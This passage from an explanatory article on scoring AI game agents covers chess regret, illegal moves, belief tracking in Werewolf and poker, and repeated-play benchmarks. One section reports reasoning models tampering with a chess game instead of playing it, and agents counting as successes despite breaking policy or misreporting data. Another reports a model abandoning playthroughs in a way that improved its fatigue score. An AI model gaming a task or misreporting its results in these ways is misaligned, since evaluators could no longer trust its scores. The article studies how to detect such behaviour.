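| 6 | Opponent | 11 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | Agent | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | Opponent | 8 | 3 | none | 0 |
| 9 | Agent | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | Opponent | 4 | 2 | none | 0 |
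| 11 | Agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The agent wins, although three of its moves turned a winning position into a losing one. Each time, the opponent then made a mistake that restored the agent's winning position, the last on turn 6. If the opponent had taken three sticks on that turn, it could have won, and the agent's first three moves would have had the same regret.

The agent's average regret is 0.5 and its optimal-move rate is 50%, which is a poor score because choosing moves at random in the same positions would give about 36%. The opponent's optimal-move rate of 40% is misleadingly high. Both of its "optimal" moves came in positions where every move lost, and it chose wrong on all three turns when a right move existed. Excluding positions where every move has the same value makes the rate more accurate and lowers the opponent's to zero.

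### Centipawns and winning chances

Nobody has solved chess, so testers use an engine, usually Stockfish, which searches ahead and estimates which side has the better position. The estimate is in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn.

centipawn loss = evaluation after the engine's best move − evaluation after the move played

Both evaluations are from the mover's side. If the best move would leave the agent 30 centipawns ahead and its actual move leaves it 170 behind, the loss is 200 centipawns.

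The same loss can be a disaster or a trifle. As *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) explains, giving up a pawn's worth of advantage in a level position may turn a draw into a defeat, but in an overwhelmingly won position it changes almost nothing. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, therefore convert centipawns into an estimated chance of winning, with a formula from the chess site Lichess that simplifies to

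winning chance = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

A drop from 0 to −100 centipawns lowers a player's chance of winning from 50% to 41%, while a drop from +1,000 to +900 lowers it only from 97.5% to 96.5%. Kolasani and colleagues call a drop in this chance of at least 30 percentage points a blunder, 20 to 30 a mistake, and 10 to 20 an inaccuracy. In a level position, a move must lower the evaluation by almost four pawns to count as a blunder.

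*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) defines a mistake differently, as any drop of 10 points or more, so mistake rates from the two papers are not comparable.

### Solvers and engines in SPIN-Bench

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models against reference players in three board games. The tic-tac-toe solver searches every possible continuation and picks at random among the best moves. For Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four, the opponent was an existing solver. For chess, it was Stockfish at several strengths. The harness gave the model a list of legal moves, and a model that attempted ten illegal moves in one turn lost the game.

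All 16 models lost every game of Connect Four and chess, so the results could not distinguish them. Yao and colleagues also recorded how often each model chose one of the reference player's three best moves. In chess, they used Stockfish at its strongest setting to evaluate the moves that models had made against Stockfish at its weakest setting.

| Model | Tic-tac-toe games drawn | Top-three moves, Connect Four | Top-three moves, chess |
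|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70% | 83.1% | 45.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 74.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 84.1% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 79.5% | 25.4% |

GPT-4o looks strong at Connect Four, although it could not draw a single game of tic-tac-toe. It looks strong partly because Connect Four never offers more than seven moves, so a random player would pick one of the top three at least 43% of the time. In chess, with about 35 legal moves on average, a random player would do so about 9% of the time. The top-three measure is also lenient. If only one move stops the opponent from completing a line of four, the second- and third-best moves both lose, but they count as successes. Under regret, either move would receive the full penalty for losing the game.

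In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), frontier models won no Connect Four games against a strong but imperfect search program. They lost after making an average of 10.3 moves, while a game played perfectly by both sides lasts 41 moves, or about 20 per player. Even in tic-tac-toe and the stick-taking game Nim, most of the smaller models tested made four to twelve errors per 100 moves, compared with about one per 200 for Gemini 3 Flash.

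### What illegal moves reveal

A move has to be legal before an engine can judge its quality.

illegal-move rate = moves that break the rules / all moves proposed

This is narrower than GameWorld's invalid action rate, which also counts answers that the harness can't read. Combining illegal moves with unreadable answers can hide the cause of a failure. *ChessArena* (2025) reports them separately. In one mode of play, o3's main problem was formatting, with 51.1% of its answers in the wrong format and only 1.6% illegal moves. It chose moves well, since 78.6% of them, apparently counting only legal moves, were top moves.

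A list of legal moves can hide a different weakness. A small model trained for chess, Qwen3-8B-Chess, had an illegal-move rate of 0.2% when *ChessArena* supplied the list and 30.7% when it didn't. Yao and colleagues supplied the list and still saw illegal moves, so they also measured whether models recovered from them. In chess, Qwen2.5-72B made about 27 illegal moves per 100 turns but lost only 7% of its games that way. GPT-3.5-turbo made 37 and lost 86%. (The published table labels these values as percentages, but they make sense only as fractions.)

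Illegal moves can help identify what caused them. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026), 12 models played Chinese chess endgames. In one setting, 70.5% of the rejected first moves would have been legal in the normal starting position. The instructions described that starting position, but the first message showed the actual endgame. Many of these errors therefore began with a contradictory prompt, although the log recorded them as illegal moves by the model.

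A bad but legal move is harder to trace to its cause. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) divides chess reasoning into nine stages, which begin with representing the board, assessing the position and proposing candidate moves. An agent that loses its queen may have forgotten where a bishop stood, missed the threat, or never considered the move that would have saved the queen. Regret is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell which error the agent made.

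### Newer models, move by move

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) scored four recent models against Stockfish in October 2026. Each model played 30 games of up to ten of its own moves, starting from the initial position and eight common openings. Before each move, the harness gave the model the position and the legal moves. Regret is measured in centipawns.

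| Model | Mean regret | Median regret | Illegal or unreadable attempts | Games lost by checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18 | 3 | 3 of 300 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 56 | 8 | 5 of 278 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,608 | 47 | 5 of 247 | 9 of 30 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7,094 | 71 | 0 of 275 | 14 of 30 |

Qwen had the best record on legality but the worst on checkmates. Its mean regret of 7,094 centipawns looks implausibly high, since all of one player's pieces and pawns are worth only about 3,900 at the start of a game. The figures for individual openings suggest that the scoring treated a forced checkmate as worth about 100,000 centipawns. If so, about 19 of Qwen's 275 moves account for nearly all of its mean. The median describes a typical move better, but the severe blunders that lose games barely affect it. Measuring regret in winning chances avoids both problems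 because no move can lower them by more than 100 points.

Comparisons between studies can mislead even when they use winning chances. Kolasani and colleagues had models play an opponent that moved at random. GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves and o4-mini, at medium reasoning effort, on 4.2%. Including mistakes and inaccuracies, 9.3% of o4-mini's moves lowered its winning chances by ten or more points, so 90.7% were free of such errors. Bhaskar and colleagues tested newer models on 1,000 positions from human games and found that 89.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's moves and 86.8% of GPT-5.6-Sol's were free of such errors.

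o4-mini clearly wasn't the best player of the three, although this measure ranks it first. The strongest model that Kolasani and colleagues tested against an engine, o3, reached an Elo of about 758. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate 2,201 for Gemini and 2,071 for Sol. The ratings use scales from different chess sites, but that can't explain a gap of more than 1,300 points. o4-mini probably scored better because of the positions it faced. A random opponent soon gives away its pieces, and when the winning chance is near 100%, few moves can lower it by ten points. Two agents' move scores are comparable only if the agents faced similar positions.

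The scores also leave out illegal and unreadable moves. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) compares a small model before and after training on single moves of a simple board game. The trained model chose optimal moves 77% of the time in completed games. The untrained model forfeited 121 of its 160 games through illegal or unreadable moves, so its optimal-move rate could not be measured. An agent that forfeits whenever a position gets complicated could have very low regret on its remaining moves.

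### One good move is seldom enough

Chai and colleagues show that one correct decision does not guarantee a win. In each of their 119 endgames, the model can force checkmate against an engine that defends, in most cases within five of its own moves. When the harness showed the board after every move, models played the engine's preferred first move in 26.1% of trials, compared with the 3.3% expected from random choice. They won only 13.9% of those trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the move 45.1% of the time and won 22.1% of its games.

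The first move still mattered. Models won only 0.8% of trials after any other legal first move, although some of those moves may also have been winning. Scoring the first move alone would make Gemini look about twice as good at these endgames as it was. A single mistake in a forced sequence is often enough to lose a won game, and a log of regret for the whole game would show where that happened.

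### Wins that conceal a failure

An agent can also win without outplaying its opponent. In a 2025 experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues, some reasoning models that were told to beat a chess engine interfered with the game instead of playing it. This is an example of *specification gaming*, in which a model gets a high score through actions its developers or users didn't intend.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the same tendency in eight settings outside chess. Every frontier model they tested showed it in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with extra reasoning training showed it 32% to 170% more often than the version without. These findings make it more believable that the chess result reflects a general tendency, but the study didn't replicate that result or estimate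 how often a current model would tamper with a chess game.

Move scores may not catch tampering. If an agent rewrites the board to put itself a queen ahead and then plays well, its centipawn loss is close to zero. Its illegal-move rate is also close to zero if the software counts only ordinary moves. A tester can catch this by replaying the recorded moves from the starting position and checking that they produce the recorded boards. That check would miss an agent that secretly runs a chess engine and copies its moves, because every position would be legitimate. A tester would find evidence of the engine in the record of tool calls.

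*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often customer-service agents make mistakes in tasks that are counted as successes. Three models handled requests for a shop and an airline, and GPT-5 judged the transcripts. Among other things, it checked whether the agent had obeyed company policy, reported data accurately, and done what it told the customer it had done. The paper calls a completed task that fails any of six such checks a *corrupt success*. Depending on the model and the business, 27% to 78% of the counted successes were corrupt.

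Excluding corrupt successes put Kimi-K2-Thinking ahead of Mistral-Large-3 in the shop, where Kimi's success rate fell from 61% to 27% and Mistral's from 68% to 16%. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline and agreed with the judge on about 94% to 95% of them. They had less evidence about violations the judge had missed, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher. But the label covers misquoted rules as well as forbidden refunds, and it doesn't imply that the agent meant to cheat.

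The same idea carries over to games as a stricter win rate:

clean win rate = wins with no breach of the rules / all games

### When perfect play is the wrong standard

Few games have a solver. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), a paper on evaluating game agents, cites solutions for Connect Four (1988) and two-player limit hold'em poker (2015). In most other games, the reference player is an engine that can be wrong and whose evaluations can change with its settings. In games with hidden cards, a solver that can see those cards will mark sensible decisions as mistakes, and a fair judgement also requires a measure of what the agent believed.

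A solver also assumes a perfect opponent. Suppose an agent can either force a draw or set a trap that loses if the opponent finds the one correct reply and wins otherwise. The solver gives the trap a regret of 0.5. But if the actual opponent misses the reply 80% of the time, the trap scores 0.8 on average and the draw 0.5, so the trap is the better choice.

A tester could allow for this by replacing the perfect opponent with a realistic one. Bhaskar and colleagues mention two engines, Maia and Allie, that predict the moves of human players at a given level. These engines could be used to estimate how often a trap would work on such players. But the agent deserves credit for the trap only if it had reason to expect the mistake, and models may be poor at predicting an opponent's moves. In the Chinese chess study, models could write out a line of play, including the opponent's replies, before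 moving. When the line was legal and the model played its first move, the engine's reply differed from the one the model had written 49.3% of the time. Some of the replies the models wrote may have been just as good as the engine's, so this is only a rough sign of weak prediction.

### Shortcuts that the rules allow

A win by an unexpected route can be legitimate. In Chinese chess, a player who keeps giving check until the position repeats loses. Twenty of the 256 wins Chai and colleagues counted came from this rule, although in one of the two settings the instructions had asked for checkmate. Because of a bug, their software first recorded these games as draws. They corrected the results, which is reasonable because the models had won under the rules.

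Eighteen of the twenty came from two endgames that the engine could not load, so a simpler program defended and blundered into the repetition. Those two of the 119 positions accounted for 56 of the 256 wins. The wins were legal, but they are weak evidence of how well the models would convert a won position against a strong defender.

Cao and colleagues found the opposite problem in the benchmark they used. Some task definitions left out legitimate ways to help the customer, so an agent could follow the policy and still fail. A tester who wants to separate clever play from cheating therefore has to decide before the games begin what the agent may do, including which files it may change and whether it may consult an engine. If the agent is told only to win, a tester can see from a log that it used an engine, but not whether that was against the rules.

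## Comparing beliefs with actions in hidden-information games

Results are especially misleading in poker and in games where some players secretly work against the others. Luck plays a large part in poker, so an agent that rightly calls a bet with a 70% chance of winning still loses 30% of the time. In team games, a player's result also depends on teammates. In *Werewolf*, a few players are secretly werewolves, who know one another and kill a player each night. Each day, everyone talks and votes to expel a suspect. A villager who correctly identifies a werewolf still loses if the others keep voting for someone else. Researchers also often have one model play every seat, in which case a change that helps both sides equally doesn't affect the win rate.

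### Belief snapshots and the Brier score

At each decision, the harness gives the agent only what a player in its seat could know, and records the action it chooses along with the probability it assigns to each hidden possibility. These saved probabilities are called a *belief snapshot*. After the game, a program compares the snapshots with the hidden truth to measure the agent's inference. It then works out which action was best given the probabilities in each snapshot, and checks whether the agent chose it.

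A common measure for the first comparison is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = average over suspects of (stated probability − truth)²

Truth is 1 for the traitor and 0 for everyone else, so a perfect score is 0.

In an invented game, one of five players is a traitor, and the group votes to expel one player. In separate games, three agents each play as the same loyal player, who has four suspects. The traitor is Ben, but each time the group expels Cal and loses.

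| | Ana | Ben (traitor) | Cal | Dee | Brier score | Agent's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 0.03 | Cal |
| Agent B | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 0.33 | Cal |
| Agent C | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 0.03 | Ben |

Agent A's score is (0.3² + 3 × 0.1²)/4 = 0.03, and Agent B's is (0.9² + 0.7² + 2 × 0.1²)/4 = 0.33. An agent that gave every suspect 25% would score 0.19. Agent A identified the traitor but failed to act on that belief, while Agent B acted sensibly on a bad inference. Agent C inferred and acted well, but the others outvoted it.

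One snapshot is weak evidence of how well an agent infers, because the traitor may have framed Cal so well that 70% was a reasonable estimate. Averaging the score over many games deals with this. If an agent always gives its top suspect 70% and is right 70% of the time, its average score is 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.12. If it is right only 40% of the time, the average is 0.21, which is worse than giving every suspect the same probability.

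A vote that contradicts the agent's own belief isn't always a mistake either. If the agent suspects Ben most but nobody else suspects him, voting for its second most likely suspect may achieve more.

### Asking the agent what it believes

In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the first half of this method to Werewolf. They took 200 seven-player games between language models and marked 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. They then put 40 configurations of open-weight models in the place of a village-side player. Each configuration rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly a villager) to +3 (strongly a werewolf), then read the message and reported how far its ratings had moved.

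Models with more than 10 billion parameters could tell the sides apart to some extent, rating true werewolves about 1.3 points more suspicious than true villagers. When a model trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by 0.94 points if the accuser was really a villager and 0.96 if a werewolf. That similarity isn't a fault in itself, since a model that trusts two speakers equally has no reason to treat their accusations differently. A better sign of credulity is that suspicion of the accused also rose when the model already distrusted the accuser, by 0.33 and 0.14 points respectively. Models with 30 billion parameters or more mostly avoided this error.

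The study tested no closed frontier models, and it showed each model its own earlier rating, which may have anchored its second rating. It also did not compare the ratings with votes.

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, measured both beliefs and actions in five small games, including two simple forms of poker. For these games, a program can closely approximate an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Kingston and colleagues compared each stated belief with the probabilities that the visible evidence would justify against an equilibrium opponent. This removes the luck that affects the Brier score, but the probabilities are exactly right only if the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy.

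The three models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, misplaced 25% to 29% of the probability in their stated beliefs. Their actions were a best response to those beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% expected by chance. In ten of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium strategy varied, the model acted the same way whatever it saw. An agent that always bets will sometimes match its stated belief by accident, so the software gives no belief score when neither the model's action nor its belief responds to the situation. Where actions did respond, Qwen and Mistral beat chance by 19 and 17 percentage points, and OLMo was four points below it. Because all three models are small, these figures are weak evidence about current frontier agents.

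### The Werewolf audit

In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (July 2026) took the beliefs from a separate program instead of asking the agents. Their audit covers 1,080 games of nine-player Werewolf in eight conditions, with deepseek-chat playing every role. Three werewolves face six good players: a seer, who can check one player each night; a witch, who can save a victim or poison someone; a hunter, who can shoot someone on dying; and three villagers.

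The program keeps a set of role probabilities for each agent and updates them after public claims, votes, deaths and whatever that agent has seen privately. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

new log-odds = old log-odds + weight of the event × direction × credibility of the source

At the start, three of the eight other players a villager faces are werewolves, so each player has a 37.5% chance of being one. If an accusation has a weight of 1, a value made up for this example, it raises the accused player's probability to 57% when the accuser's credibility is 0.8 and to 42% when it is 0.2. Gao and colleagues set the real weights by hand. Anyone can trace why a probability changed, but the snapshots show the program's beliefs, which some agents receive as advice in their prompts.

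These are the four main conditions:

| Who sees the beliefs | Games | Good side wins | Top suspect is a werewolf | Separation | Action matches top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | | | |
| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% | 68.6% | 0.356 | 20.7% |
| Good side only | 150 | 25.3% | 49.3% | 0.043 | 37.0% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 89.9% | 0.803 | 9.2% |

*Separation* is the average werewolf probability given to true werewolves minus the average given to everyone else.

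The first two conditions used the same 200 seeds. Showing the beliefs to everyone turned 58 of the good side's losses into wins and 21 of its wins into losses, an imbalance very unlikely to be due to chance. Gao and colleagues do not conclude that better inference caused the gain. If it had, showing beliefs to the good side alone should have helped that side most, but the good side won more often when only the werewolves saw them. With 150 games in each of those two conditions, the six-point difference between them could be due to chance.

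Werewolves know their partners, which inflates the accuracy figures for the "everyone" condition. When only the good side saw beliefs, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, not far above the 37.5% expected from a random pick at the start. True werewolves received a probability only four percentage points higher than everyone else. If the average Brier score of 0.160 is taken over players, it compares with 0.234 for giving each of the eight others a 37.5% chance of being a werewolf, but the werewolves' knowledge of their partners also accounts for part of that improvement.

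The 20.7% match between actions and beliefs also combines werewolves with good players. Werewolves matched only 9% of the time, but this is no sign of failure, because a werewolf's top suspect is normally its own partner, whom it has good reason to spare. Good players followed the advice 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among eight players. Since the advice was barely better than chance, the program's weak inference looks like a bigger problem than the agents' reluctance to follow it.

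### Reasonable overrides and harmful deviations

Gao and colleagues define three ways an agent can depart from the program's beliefs. In a *harmful deviation*, the agent ignores a useful belief and hurts its own side. In a *justified override*, the agent departs from a vague or incomplete belief because it can see better evidence. A *strategic deviation* is deliberate deception, as when a werewolf votes against its partner to look innocent.

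To tell harmful deviations from the rest, a reviewer needs to know how clearly the top suspect stood out, what else the agent could see, and everyone's true role. Knowing the roles isn't enough, because an agent that ignored good advice may have picked a werewolf by luck. The audit stored the necessary records but did not classify or count the deviations, so the harmful share is unknown.

It did count wrong poisonings, which can be identified without judging motives. Without beliefs, the witch used poison in 29 of 200 games and hit a good player 22 times. With beliefs, she used it in 11 games and hit a good player four times. She poisoned seven werewolves in each condition, so the improvement came entirely from using poison less often. A list of uncertain probabilities might have made her more cautious even if they were wrong.

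In another test, Gao and colleagues instructed agents more firmly to follow the top suspect. Agreement rose only from 25% to 28%, and the good side's win rate fell from 41% to 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 80 games per version. They suggest that no suspect stood out clearly enough for the instruction to help.

### Fallback moves and server load

A comparison of beliefs and actions is valid only if the agent chose the recorded action. When the agent's answer is unreadable or breaks the rules, the audit's software substitutes a safe legal move, called a *fallback*. Fallbacks can favour one side. If the witch's answer fails, she does nothing that night, but if one werewolf's answer fails, the others can still choose a victim. If an overloaded server causes more failures, the extra fallbacks could therefore look like a change in strategy.

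*Fallback accounting* means logging every substituted move, failed request and retry. In the 200 games where everyone saw beliefs, the agents made 11,724 decisions with no failed requests and 28 fallbacks (0.24%). The good side's net gain was 58 − 21 = 37 wins, so the fallbacks could not explain all of it even if each one had won the good side a game. The published count doesn't cover the games without beliefs, where fallbacks could have made the good side lose some games.

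To test the effect of load, Gao and colleagues repeated the condition in which everyone saw beliefs, but with a concurrency of 32 instead of four. No requests failed at either level, so failed requests probably didn't cause the main result. The test is weaker evidence that load has no effect on play, because the good side won 30% of the 100 high-load games, compared with 39% at the lower load. A gap that size would arise by chance about one time in nine.

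### Capability profiles from generated card games

Games also differ in what they demand of an agent, so its results across many games can show which demands it handles badly. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, May 2026) compared nine models in over 36,000 matches of two-player card games. A program generated the games, so the models could not have memorised them. The study described each model's strengths along six axes: state space, temporal depth, information sensitivity, opponent modelling, risk and brittleness. A revision that November (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) expanded the tournament to twelve models and 40,412 matches, and replaced the six axes with five.

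The 50 games combine betting with other actions, such as peeking at cards or swapping them. Two models play each deal twice, switching seats in between, which cancels much of the luck of the cards. A model's strength is the average number of chips it wins per game, adjusted for its opponents.

The axis scores come from simulations that involve no language models. A program creates 200 random strategies and keeps the better half. At sampled decisions, it plays out each legal action under the same 360 combinations of opponent, later play and hidden cards.

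| Axis | What the program computes |
|---|---|
| State space | Logarithm of the number of different situations that players reach in 3,000 random deals |
| Temporal contingency | Share of the variation in results that arises because an action suits some combinations better than others |
| Opponent dependence | How much the relative value of the actions changes from one opponent to another |
| Precision | Value of the best action minus the average value of its nearest alternatives |
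| Information | Chips that a search program loses when it ignores its own cards |

The program divides the last three by the typical spread of results in that game.

To see how temporal contingency is scored, suppose that betting wins three chips against a weak hand and loses one against a strong hand, while checking wins one chip against either. The four results, 3, −1, 1 and 1, have a variance of 2. Half of that variance arises because the agent wins more against a weak hand, averaged over the two actions. The other half arises because betting is better against a weak hand and checking is better against a strong one, so the score is 0.5. The name is a little misleading, because a one-move game with a hidden coin can have the maximum score even though it requires no planning.

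A *capability profile* comes from fitting

strength in a game = baseline + sum of (slope × axis score) + remainder

to each model's results, with axis scores in standard deviations. A slope of +0.37 means that the model wins 0.37 more chips per game, relative to the other models, when the axis score rises by one standard deviation. These three models have similar overall strength:

| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
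|---|---|---|---|
| Overall strength, excluding Llama 3.3 | +0.41 | +0.40 | +0.35 |
| State space | +0.06 | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Temporal contingency | +0.37 | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Opponent dependence | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Precision | −0.07 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Information | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

GPT-5.4 gains most where the best action depends on how the deal unfolds, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gains most where there are many possible situations. Gemini 3.8 Flash played only three opponents, so its profile is less certain. Across all twelve models, only 11 of the 60 slopes differ clearly from zero, and six of those are for temporal contingency. A further test found evidence of only one shared pattern, which is also closely related to temporal contingency. The profiles therefore contain less information than their five axes suggest.

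*Jaggedness* measures how much a model's results jump between games with similar axis scores. The researchers first divide the model's relative strength in each game by the spread of payoffs under random play. They then predict it from the other 49 games with a smooth curve over the five axes:

jaggedness = √(variance of the prediction errors − average squared sampling error)

If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the typical sampling error is 0.16, jaggedness is √(0.0400 − 0.0256), or 0.12. Subtracting the sampling variance keeps a model from looking erratic just because it played few games. Llama 3.3 70B scores 0.35, far above the rest. The May version described GPT-5 and Claude as noticeably more volatile than Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the revision, GPT-5.4 scores 0.12, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.10 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.08, but the study can't resolve differences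 below about 0.1.

When the software couldn't read a model's answer, it played a random legal move instead. These fallbacks had little influence on these results, because they made up at most 0.33% of any model's moves and seven of the twelve models had none.

In one three-card game, a player's belief about the opponent can determine the result. Both players know who holds the Queen. In equilibrium, the opponent always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack nine times in 13. An opponent who bets therefore holds the Jack with probability (9/13)/(1 + 9/13), or 41%, and the player with the Queen does equally well by calling or folding. In the tournament, the bettor almost always had the King. GPT-5.4 folded the Queen, which was right against these opponents. DeepSeek-V3.1 reasoned that the Jack and the King were equally likely, and called every time. Its calls followed from that belief,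 so the belief needed correcting.

### When a stated belief doesn't drive the move

A model may have chosen its move on grounds other than the belief it states when asked. Kingston and colleagues ask for the belief after the action, in a separate request that doesn't reveal the action, so the model can't adjust its belief to justify what it did. Even so, a mismatch between belief and action could mean either that the model ignored its stated belief or that it acted on a different one it never stated.

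In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained *probes* on three open-weight models. Probes are simple programs that predict a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, from a model's internal activity. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the model's own statements, so a model's internal activity can contain better information than its stated beliefs. Acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. When the researchers shifted the internal activity towards a particular belief, the actions changed only slightly.

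*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also uses probes, in a grid world where nothing is hidden. It divides an agent's expected regret into two parts:

expected regret = belief–action gap + value of perfect information

In the voting example, a vote for the traitor is worth 1. Given Agent A's beliefs, its vote for Cal had an expected value of 0.1, while its best vote had an expected value of 0.7 and a vote with perfect information would have had a value of 1. Its expected regret was 0.9, of which 0.6 came from not choosing the best vote given its beliefs and 0.3 came from lacking perfect information. If the calculation uses a stated belief instead of a decoded one, it is only as accurate as the agent's report of what it believes.

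Testers who can't see inside a model can change the belief it receives and check whether its actions change accordingly. Gao and colleagues removed the probabilities from the prompt but kept its general structure. They also propose shuffling the probabilities but have not yet run that test. If shuffled probabilities helped the good side as much as real ones, the benefit could not come from the content of the beliefs. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) instead presents an agent for the hidden-role game Avalon that is designed to use tracked role probabilities to guide its actions. This makes the source of a move clearer, but it tests the combined system and reveals little about the model's own beliefs.

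Shadarevian and colleagues compared how models played with and without a correct description of a programmed opponent's strategy. On five solved games, they scored the worst possible response as 0 and the best as 1. With the description, GPT-5.4 improved from 0.81 to 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.71 to 1.01 (values above 1 are sampling error). Both played almost perfectly when told the opponent's strategy, so their lower scores without the description came from not knowing it. Llama 3.3 scored 0.53 in both cases, which suggests that it failed to use what it had read, although its score without the description could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 0.79.

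## Repeated play measured against human players

GPT-5.4 and Claude played almost perfectly once they were told the opponent's strategy. People usually have to work out an opponent's strategy by losing a few games and trying something else. To test whether an agent can do the same, researchers have it play one game many times, with some way to carry lessons from one attempt to the next. They also need human players for comparison, to show how much improvement is reasonable to expect.

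### Ten playthroughs of an obscure board game

In EBR-bench, a model repeatedly plays the board game Earthborne Rangers and can write notes to itself. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced the benchmark in July. The player explores a wilderness, deals with animals and obstacles, and completes missions. Few people play the game, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies for it. The game requires both long-range planning and careful play on each turn. It consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision matters little.

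The benchmark covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. An experienced human player takes two to four hours to play those five days and can complete up to 21 objectives. In the July tests, models played them 10 or 30 times with access to the rulebook, a card database and a map. The models were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count, so they could use the earlier ones to experiment.

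Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played 30 times each, and their scores stayed roughly flat. All three remained far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player reached. Newer models did modestly better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher. Models released since the July result do improve with practice, so that result is out of date. Its measures of play are still useful because they showed where the models lost points.

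### Fatigue per round

In Earthborne Rangers, damage takes the form of *fatigue*, which moves cards from the top of the player's deck to a separate stack instead of reducing hit points, as damage does in most games. The day ends when the deck runs out. The deck is therefore the player's health, remaining time and supply of cards, and fatigue reduces all three.

fatigue per round = cards lost to fatigue / rounds played

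| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day | 24 / (1 + fatigue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The first two columns of figures come from Epoch AI. The last column, calculated here for comparison, shows how many rounds a 24-card deck would last if the player used up one card per round in the normal way, in addition to fatigue. The calculation fits all three published values. It also implies that avoiding fatigue helps better players more. Cutting fatigue by one card per round adds 1.5 rounds to a random player's day but 3.7 rounds to GPT-5.5's.

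Epoch AI places the models closer to random play than to the expert, but how much closer depends on the unit. On a scale where random play is 0% and the expert is 100%, a fatigue of 2.1 scores 48%, while 7.7 rounds per day scores 25%. The rounds figure is probably the better guide to an agent's chances, because the agent needs rounds to complete objectives.

Much of the fatigue came from poor priorities. The models often went straight for the objective and took avoidable damage, whereas an expert first neutralises nearby threats using few resources. The models also left useful cards unplayed, and both habits persisted through thirty playthroughs.

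### Decks and a strategy guide

Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. The player chooses one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 basic types of deck. *Deck diversity*, a form of exploration coverage, is the number of these types that an agent tries while it is free to experiment.

The models tried few of them. Each model's most-used type made up between 50% and 100% of its practice playthroughs. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the newer Opus 4.8.

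Low diversity doesn't fully explain the low scores, however, since Opus 4.8 still outscored Opus 4.1. An agent with ten playthroughs also has only eight for practice, so even if it never repeated a type, it would try only a quarter of the types. It would have just one score for each, and a good deck can score badly in a single game.

Epoch AI then gave the models a guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of. With the guide, a model no longer had to discover a good strategy but still had to carry it out. The models completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives than in the basic ten-playthrough test, which left them well short of 20. This suggested most of the difficulty lay in carrying out a strategy.

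A later version of the guide, which recommended a particular deck and set out the steps to follow, raised scores by more than the earlier one. The apparent inability to use advice was therefore partly due to the earlier guide being too general.

### Low fatigue from abandoned games

Gemini 3.1 Pro had very low fatigue in some of its 30 playthroughs because it had stopped playing properly. To reach the six playthroughs that counted, it ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could, using ways to end a day that added no fatigue. This wasted a sixth of its practice but improved its fatigue figure, which would normally be a sign of good tactics.

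Counting rounds would reveal this. A day with 0.6 fatigue per round should last about 15 rounds, so if it lasted only two or three, something other than an empty deck must have ended it. Reports should therefore list fatigue alongside the number of rounds and objectives.

### A perfect score from one card

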